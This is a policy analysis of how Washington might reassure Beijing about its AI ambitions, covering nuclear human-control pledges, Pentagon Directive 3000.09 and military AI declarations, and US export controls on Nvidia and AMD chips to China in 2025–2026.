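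The Shenzhen pledge could constrain a dominance-seeking government more, depending on what it means. A strike meant to disarm China would probably require thousands of coordinated actions within minutes, including attacking launchers and intercepting any surviving missiles. The attack might be too slow to work if a human had to approve each action, but the pledge would hardly limit it if one person only had to approve the whole operation at the start.

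A restrained government, too, would have some reasons to dislike the strict version. Warships, for example, carry defensive guns that can fire automatically, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to react. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of restrained governments would accept the strict version but only 35 percent of dominance-seeking ones would. The observer who began 80 percent sure that Washington sought dominance would be 67 percent sure after Washington accepted it, compared with 79 percent after a declaration that required no sacrifice.

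That gain could vanish if China had no way to check compliance. If 65 percent of dominance-seeking governments accepted the rule instead of 35 percent, because they expected to ignore it without being noticed, the observer's suspicion would return to 79 percent.

Checking compliance would be very difficult. Sullivan, Vaynman and Volpe all expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. An inspector with full access to a command system might find software that recommends a strike and waits for an officer's approval, but a later change to a few lines of code could remove the approval step.

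The United States could also abandon either pledge easily. When a reporter asked Sullivan in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." The Lima affirmation appeared in readouts, not in a ratified treaty, and a president can replace a predecessor's memorandum. The Shenzhen pledge would be even easier to drop, because without a text the two sides could disagree about whether anyone had broken it.

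However, Trump returned to the idea two years after Lima, although he belongs to a different party from Biden and has reversed much of what Biden did. This is some evidence that American support for human control can survive a change of president. It doesn't show that the pledge caused the support, since any president would probably want to keep the launch decision.

Beijing's replies don't suggest that either pledge changed its view of American intentions. In Lima, Xi told Biden that trust would suffer if the United States said one thing and did another, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also warned against attempts to contain China and to suppress it from a "position of strength". In Shenzhen, Xi treated human control as a safety problem that both countries shared. He may well have meant it, but he could cooperate on safety while still fearing American ambitions.

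Bessent also argued that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. These positions are consistent because both sides could keep humans in charge of their weapons while racing to build better ones. For the same reason, China can learn very little from the agreement about what the United States wants to do with its lead.

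### What the pledges may still achieve

Sullivan presented the Lima sentence as a first step, not as proof of American goodwill. He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything about either technology. He said that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there.

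On this view, a pledge can be useful even if it reveals nothing about intentions. A shared rule gives officers and lawyers on each side something to cite when a colleague proposes to automate another step in the launch process. It could also ease some of the pressure to automate, if each side believes the other still waits for a human to decide. If Chinese commanders thought American machines could start a nuclear attack in seconds, they might want machines that could respond just as fast, and American commanders would then have the same reason to speed up.

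A short statement can also last for decades. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three leaders in Shenzhen repeated those words 41 years later. It is much harder to tell whether the words have restrained anyone. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, welcomed the leaders' decision to repeat them but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

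The Lima statement also made AI and nuclear weapons a subject Beijing was willing to discuss with Washington. Sullivan points out that the two governments worked together on a risk while competing hard for leadership in AI. Their talks in Geneva earlier in 2024 had produced no significant results but had identified areas of risk that needed more work. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the human-control sentence was the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's.

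It is less clear that Lima led to anything further. In January 2026, fourteen months after the meeting, Sullivan was still saying that both countries needed "to get started" on senior-level diplomacy. The two countries agreed on a channel for AI safety that September, but China might have done so without the Lima statement, because AI had become much more capable by then and Beijing had its own reasons to worry about accidents.

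A pledge can also help with verification later, because inspectors need a rule to check against. Sullivan notes that nuclear arms control procedures took years to devise, and that diplomats then spent decades maintaining them. But a rule as loose as Bessent's would be little help to inspectors, who would first need to know what counts as a major action and what a human must do to be involved.

### Making a pledge more informative

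The two governments could begin by defining their terms. They might agree that the decision to use nuclear weapons includes judging that an attack is under way. A person would then have to check any AI warning against separate evidence before it could be presented to a leader as fact. The governments could also list the conventional operations they regard as major. Listing strikes on nuclear forces, early-warning satellites and command centers would matter most for reassurance, since a state planning to disarm its rival would need to attack those targets.

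They could also specify what a human has to do. An officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations in a minute isn't exercising much judgment. A useful rule might require that the person see the evidence behind each recommendation, have enough time to question it, and be able to reject it without special permission.

Each side could then describe its procedures in general terms. The United States might explain which parts of its warning system use AI, how many people must confirm an alert, and what happens when the software and a human analyst disagree. It might also say what happens if the president can't be reached, since a system that launched automatically in that case would defeat the purpose of the pledge. None of this requires handing over codes or revealing where commanders would shelter. But some details would help an attacker. If China knew exactly how long a human check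 took, it could plan an attack to fit within that time.

A deceptive government could still invent these descriptions. Regular meetings between the officers who run the two nuclear forces would make this harder. The officers could work through the same hypothetical false alarm, explain who would decide what at each step, and meet again six months later to discuss how new software had changed their answers. Contradictions between officers, or between what they said and what intelligence agencies observed, would give each side some basis for judging whether the other was telling the truth. A government with hostile plans could rehearse its officers, but it would find a false account harder to maintain over several years of meetings than in a single readout.

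Such meetings could be held as part of the Shenzhen declaration's dialogue on nuclear risks, though Reuters notes that the leaders gave no timetable. Beijing has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. Officers could discuss false alarms without discussing warhead numbers, which might make the subject easier for China to accept. But Russia would also take part, and it opposed this kind of language before Lima, so separate talks between Washington and Beijing might get further.

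Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. As a simpler first step, they could issue the Shenzhen understanding there as one agreed sentence in English and Chinese. If Xi declined, Washington would have good reason to doubt that he had ever accepted Bessent's version.

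## Opening American military AI to outside view

Even if the United States pledges that humans will stay in charge, Chinese planners must still guess how it builds, tests and uses military AI. Washington could reduce that guesswork with confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually voluntary, that make one side's military activity easier for the other to interpret and a mistaken response less likely. The Pentagon already publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and in 2023 the United States persuaded dozens of countries to endorse a set of principles on military AI.

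### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January revision of a directive first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself, while a drone that searches an area and chooses which tanks to hit is autonomous.

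The directive bans neither kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with the situation.

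Most autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise end the engagement or request instructions. Before the armed forces can field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official for a second review. The reviewers look for results from realistic tests, a finished legal review, adequate training, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If its algorithms, mission or targets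 later change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from these reviews, along with supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed systems at all, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

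These gaps matter a great deal in Beijing because the directive does not cover the cyberattacks or the unarmed satellites and aircraft that a disarming strike might rely on. It also barely applies to software that recommends targets to a human. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat this whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right.

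Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision mainly clarified the approval process, with a flowchart and a working group to help officials through it. The revision added no major limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The final version has ten measures, none of them legally binding. Endorsing states agree, for example, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that military AI should have well-defined purposes and undergo rigorous testing, and that forces should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks (2023)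 explain each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the declaration.

The declaration asks states for only limited openness to outsiders. One measure calls for methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent to a state's "relevant defense personnel", but Steene and Jenks stress that this gives outsiders no right to see them. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

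Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by November 1, 2023. The total rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and to 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024 (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). The endorsers listed by the U.S. State Department (2023) include Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Liberia and Libya, but China did not join.

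Beijing does not seem to have explained that decision publicly. It endorsed the "Call to Action" from the same summit in The Hague, so it did not object to every general text on the subject. China then declined to endorse the document from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, though the United States did. Neither country endorsed the document from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), RSIS, a Singaporean research institute, counted 40 endorsements from the 85 states that attended. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, so military AI was not the only reason for the low number.

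Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes the reasons that Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave for both refusals. In Jin's account, China found the principles vague, feared that they would lock in the advantage of the countries that had moved first, and wanted room to catch up. Those objections would apply at least as strongly to a declaration that Washington itself had written. Jin thought the United States had refused in order to protect its lead and keep its plans ambiguous, while presenting itself as a responsible user of AI to pressure its rivals.

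Jin was not speaking for the Chinese government, but someone who shares this reading would treat each new American statement about responsible AI as part of the competition, so publishing principles may achieve little. China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and said that China would maintain "policy transparency". Washington could reasonably ask what that transparency would include.

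### American policy in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, stops companies from disabling military AI and also sets the broader American strategy. It orders agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and to remove unnecessary barriers to their use. It also requires that military AI be reliable, controllable, lawful and well tested. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", a phrase that anyone in Beijing who fears a decisive strategic advantage will notice before the passages on testing.

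The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether such a hurried revision would weaken protection against friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

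Trump's memorandum also rescinded Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and its associated guidance, which had repeated the Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon may well have kept an equivalent rule, but foreign readers can no longer cite that one as current policy. The new memorandum provides for a classified annex, so they know part of the policy is secret.

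In the same year the Pentagon fought Anthropic, whose model Claude the military already used, over who may limit military uses of AI. The Pentagon had asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let its model be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. According to the Congressional Research Service, a district court temporarily blocked the orders in March, but an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay in April.

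The dispute is weak evidence of American aims. A suspicious analyst might conclude that Washington had punished a company for insisting on a limit that would have reassured China, but a restrained government could object to a contractor deciding how it may defend the country. The dispute does make companies' published terms of use a less reliable guide to what the military will do.

Congress has pushed for more disclosure. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and must report to them every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defense act for 2026 added a section titled "Notification of waivers", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These notices go to committees, so Chinese analysts may never see them.

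In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That would prevent a later administration from dropping the process by revising a Pentagon document. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

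### What Washington could disclose

The easiest information to release is how the review process works in practice. The Pentagon has said very little about how it has applied Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop. It could publish yearly totals of the systems that officials submitted, approved, rejected and exempted by waiver. These totals would reveal almost nothing about how any weapon performs. But if reviewers had never rejected anything, or if waivers outnumbered reviews, outsiders would learn that the process was weaker than the written policy suggests.

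Washington could also list the uses of AI it forbids. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. A public rule against sending autonomous weapons to attack another country's nuclear forces would do more to reassure Beijing than either ban, because it would directly address the fear of a disarming strike.

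Incident reports would be harder for the Pentagon to accept, since publishing them means admitting failure. The committee's draft would create a repository for malfunctions, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon could release a summary a year later that gave the type of system, the general cause and any change in procedure, without the details an enemy could use to reproduce the fault. In a crisis, China would need to hear about an incident within minutes, which would require a direct channel between the two governments.

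The United States could also announce large exercises in advance, giving the dates, the area and the approximate number of uncrewed vehicles, because hundreds of drones taking off together can look like the start of an attack. China could check much of this information with its own radars and satellites. There is a precedent in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and European states agreed to give 21 days' notice of maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops.

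American forces could also mark autonomous ships and aircraft with a distinctive light or radio signal. A Chinese captain who saw one turn sharply toward his ship would then know that software might have made the decision, and could wait before treating the turn as a deliberate threat. But crews may handle a vehicle more roughly once they know nobody is aboard. In December 2016, for example, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it several days later. Commanders would also want to switch the markings off in wartime, so China might take missing markings as a sign of an impending attack.

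### One drone's passage through review

Suppose the Pentagon published an account of how it approved a drone that hunts for mobile radars in an area chosen by a commander. The account would begin with the drone's classification. If an operator had to approve every target, the drone would be semi-autonomous and could skip both senior reviews. Just Security describes a similar real case. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and work as a group, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The drones are potentially autonomous, but their design and operating rules make them semi-autonomous.

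In this example the drone chooses which radars to attack, so it needs approval. The account gives the dates of both reviews and the offices that took part. It states that the drone stops searching when it leaves the assigned area or runs out of time, that testers tried to fool it with decoys, and that the approval covers only radars. The Pentagon withholds the drone's range, its error rate and the number it plans to buy.

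A Chinese analyst could learn from this that senior officials had approved the weapon, which makes it less likely that a unit had improvised it on its own. If the drone attacked something outside its assigned area, the analyst would have more reason than before to suspect a malfunction. And if American forces later began training with it against mock missile launchers, the analyst would have good reason to ask whether the new target had gone through a new review.

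The analyst could not tell whether the drone was still running the software the reviewers had approved, or whether a secret waiver had since widened its use. The account would also reveal little about the weapon's purpose. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. If a president ordered an attack on China's early-warning radars, that attack would be intended, so the drone could pass every test and then take part in a first strike. A government planning such a strike would want thorough testing, because a disarming attack has to work the first time.

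Both kinds of government might therefore publish the account. Suppose that 80 percent of restrained governments would do so, and 60 percent of those seeking dominance. The observer who began 80 percent sure that Washington sought dominance would end up 75 percent sure. Suppose instead that the account also committed the United States never to use the drone against nuclear forces or their warning systems, and that China had some way to check this. If 60 percent of restrained governments but only 20 percent of dominance-seeking ones would publish an account with that commitment, the observer would end up 57 percent sure. Nearly all of the extra reassurance depends on China being able to check the commitment.

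### Software, secrecy and what outsiders can watch

Checking is difficult because a software update could remove the need for an operator's approval without visibly changing the weapon. Directive 3000.09 would require a new review, but a foreign government would have to take the Pentagon's word that one had taken place. Jin argues that both countries stayed out of the 2026 document partly because military AI involves such sensitive secrets that rules about it are hard to verify or enforce, and each side fears that the other would cheat.

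Publishing more technical detail could make matters worse. If the Pentagon revealed that a swarm of drones had found 95 percent of its targets in a realistic test, Chinese planners would worry more about their missile launchers. If the figure were 40 percent, they would worry less, but they would want to know which decoys had worked and might buy more of them. The Pentagon has the most reason to hide the results that would best help China judge American capabilities. Review procedures are safer to publish because they reveal neither how well a weapon performs nor how to defeat it.

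Procedures and organizations are also easier to observe than code. A military that trains thousands of people to follow a rule leaves evidence in manuals, courses, budgets and exercises, and it can't quickly rewrite all of them. For example, Hegseth announced the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and on November 30 the officials in charge issued a one-page memo setting deadlines to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. Two days later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) made the contents public. Creating such a command also requires legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

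Outsiders can use this sort of evidence to check what the Pentagon publishes about itself. The directive requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions and gives the Pentagon's independent test office a large role in it. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A Chinese analyst who compared the two documents would have good reason to doubt that testing will be that rigorous.

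Washington could quickly invent a flowchart, but deceiving China for long with a sham review system would be fairly hard, because it would require staff, test ranges and years of consistent testimony to Congress. Even so, a government seeking dominance might run an honest review system for its ordinary weapons and keep a few programs outside it. Studying a military's organizations therefore reveals much more about the scale of its AI effort, and the care taken with it, than about its purpose.

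Greater openness would also have to show China something reassuring. In 2026 China could see the United States building a command for autonomous warfare, proposing to cut its test office and speeding up the adoption of AI. Restoring the test office's budget would be a small step in the other direction, which Chinese analysts could confirm from public documents. It would also slow the fielding of new weapons somewhat, and a government in a hurry to dominate its rivals would probably be less willing to accept that delay than a restrained one.

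## Narrowing the controls on AI chips

Promising human control or publishing review procedures would be a small concession for the United States, but loosening its controls on AI chips would be a much larger one, because every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese company adds to a rival's computing power. In theory, that should make looser controls a convincing signal, since a government planning to dominate China would be especially unwilling to supply it with chips. In 2025 and 2026, Washington loosened the controls twice and then tightened them, which provides some evidence of how Beijing interprets such steps.

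### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the main rules in October 2022. Companies need a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and BIS normally denies it. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which includes nearly every advanced chip. Other rules restrict exports of chipmaking machinery and sales to companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist.

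BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, also matters, especially for running a finished model. The figures below are approximate and are based on the manufacturers' specifications.

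| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | License policy for China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the policy a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies of military importance and normal trade in the rest. In April 2023 he denied that it was a technology blockade. But in September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, he had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible". A Chinese reader could easily conclude from this that Washington wanted to hold China back.

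American analysts have described the policy in harsher terms. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* lists strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries among the aims of the 2022 rules. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wrote in a 2023 commentary that the government intended its controls to slow China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI.

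The scope of the controls has also grown. BIS tightened its chip limits in October 2023 and later added 140 companies to the Entity List in a single update, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration dropped before enforcing it.

Some of this growth has a fairly innocent explanation. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 rules relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after a sale. Officials also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. A government would have had to widen the limits whether it only wanted the original ones to work or wanted to cripple Chinese AI.

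### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 export limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale there in April 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, explains that officials saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint because it was useful for running trained models. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

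That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The two governments came closer to a real exchange of restraint that autumn. On September 29, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China answered with sweeping new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, each side suspended its new measure for a year. But the U.S. rule was only a month old, so suspending it gave China little that it hadn't had a month earlier.

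On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, had memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and were already on sale in the United States.

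The conditions capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half of those to American customers, and exports could not delay any American order. Applicants had to certify that the sale complied with the bans on military users and uses, and name remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory, working in the United States, had to test samples from each shipment. Because this brought chips from Taiwan into the country, the government could collect the 25 percent as an import tariff.

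The performance limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200. Officials seem to have chosen them to fit products that American companies wanted to sell, not to address a particular military danger.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in January, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already complaining that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In May, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no reports that any H200s had reached China, and attributed this to Chinese restrictions on purchases.

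ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

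On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending October 25. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that is 96,000 chips. So the Hong Kong stockpile must include many chips from other quarters, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

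### The tightening of November 16, 2026

The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Existing rules required a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. But the subsidiary could pay a Malaysian data center to run its programs on identical chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes this route for large customers. Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or a subsidiary of one and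 the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The bureau considers those five countries likely places for chips to be diverted.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s, less than a tenth of what Beijing had let several companies import. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

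BIS left some room for civilian business. It will review applications for these data centers case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, because they pose less of a threat to security. But the stated purpose is to "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, and that includes Chinese companies with no military customers.

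The immediate cause of the rule was an American scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. American authorities were investigating the Singapore company over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Congress was also demanding action, and the House had passed a bill to control remote access.

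Bessent had criticized Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a conflict with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump was right, concern for relations with Beijing slowed enforcement, but gave way within days once the case became a domestic scandal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. This would also have interested Chinese analysts, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had called for a constructive relationship with China only six days earlier.

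Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, three days before he met Xi. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions economic coercion and an unjustified attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

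Bessent did little to soften the message after the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, credited Trump with a "very firm line", and said the government had curtailed remote access. He also said the United States wanted to "de-risk" rather than decouple the two economies.

### What the easing could tell Beijing

The sale of H200s could have reassured China only if Chinese observers believed that Washington thought it was giving up something valuable. American officials instead described the sale as a gain for the United States. Trump said that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said in the bureau's announcement that the policy would strengthen America's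 "technology ecosystem".

Someone in Beijing who remembered Lutnick's remark could see a third motive, which is to make China dependent on American chips. Chinese developers who wrote their software for Nvidia chips would find it harder to switch to Huawei's, and Washington could later threaten to cut off their supply. A government seeking dominance might want that leverage more than a restrained one would.

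An observer might, for example, start the year 80 percent sure that Washington seeks dominance. If 50 percent of restrained governments would have approved the H200 sales, and 40 percent of dominance-seeking ones would have done so for the money or the leverage, the approval should lower that figure to 76 percent. If 60 percent of restrained governments would have issued the November rule, because smuggling embarrasses any government, and 80 percent of dominance-seeking ones would have issued it, the rule should raise the figure to 81 percent, slightly above where it started.

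The commercial argument was probably unavoidable. A president who told Congress he was selling powerful chips to China as a sacrifice for peace would face a revolt, so he would say instead that the sale helped America. But the more convincing that argument is, the less reason China has to see the sale as restraint.

The policy was also easy to reverse. Washington had blocked the H20 and then released it within about three months, and case-by-case review lets officials go back to refusing licenses without writing a new rule. A later president can't recall chips that have reached a Chinese data center, so delivered hardware was the most durable part of the signal. Beijing accepted few of the chips.

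### Distrust or industrial policy

Bessent blamed the weak sales on a "paucity of orders," which he linked to China's effort to build its own chips. This is only partly right, because Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government would let in. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described a dispute within the Chinese government. Leading AI companies needed the computing power, especially for work that Chinese chips could not yet do, but officials concerned with security would accept American chips only as a stopgap.

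Beijing could have had two different reasons to hold back. It may have distrusted Washington and feared a sudden cutoff or a backdoor in the chips, in which case a reliable American promise of supply should increase imports. Or it may have been pursuing industrial policy and wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei so that Huawei could improve. The promise would then make little difference, and might even be unwelcome, because dependable Nvidia chips would be stronger competition for Huawei.

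Some of the evidence suggests that China limits chip imports as a matter of industrial policy. Beijing rationed the H200 instead of banning it, as a government might if it wanted to relieve a shortage while keeping most of the market for domestic suppliers. In 2015, seven years before the American controls, China had also adopted targets for making more of its own chips. It would probably limit imports even if it trusted Washington completely.

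The questions about backdoors suggest distrust, although they would also suit a government that wanted to protect Huawei. Distrust and protectionism are hard to separate because depending on a foreign supplier is dangerous mainly if the supplier might cut you off. Each new American restriction therefore gives Huawei's supporters in Beijing a stronger argument. No American promise could remove a further objection, noted by Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS in the DigiChina forum, that H200s would tie China's AI industry more closely to Taiwan, where TSMC makes them.

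Industrial policy probably explains most of the low imports, with distrust making the policy easier to defend. Washington therefore shouldn't use H200 sales to measure whether reassurance is working.

### What narrower controls would look like

To reassure China, the controls would need a single published purpose. In January 2026 BIS said that its conditions would help ensure that China's advanced computing did not exceed America's. By November the purpose had shifted from staying ahead to undermining Chinese companies' training of advanced models. Washington could instead declare that it wants to keep American chips out of nuclear weapons design, military cyber operations and similar work, and that it doesn't aim to slow civilian AI in China. BIS could then publish yearly totals of refusals and the reasons for them, which outsiders could compare with the declared purpose.

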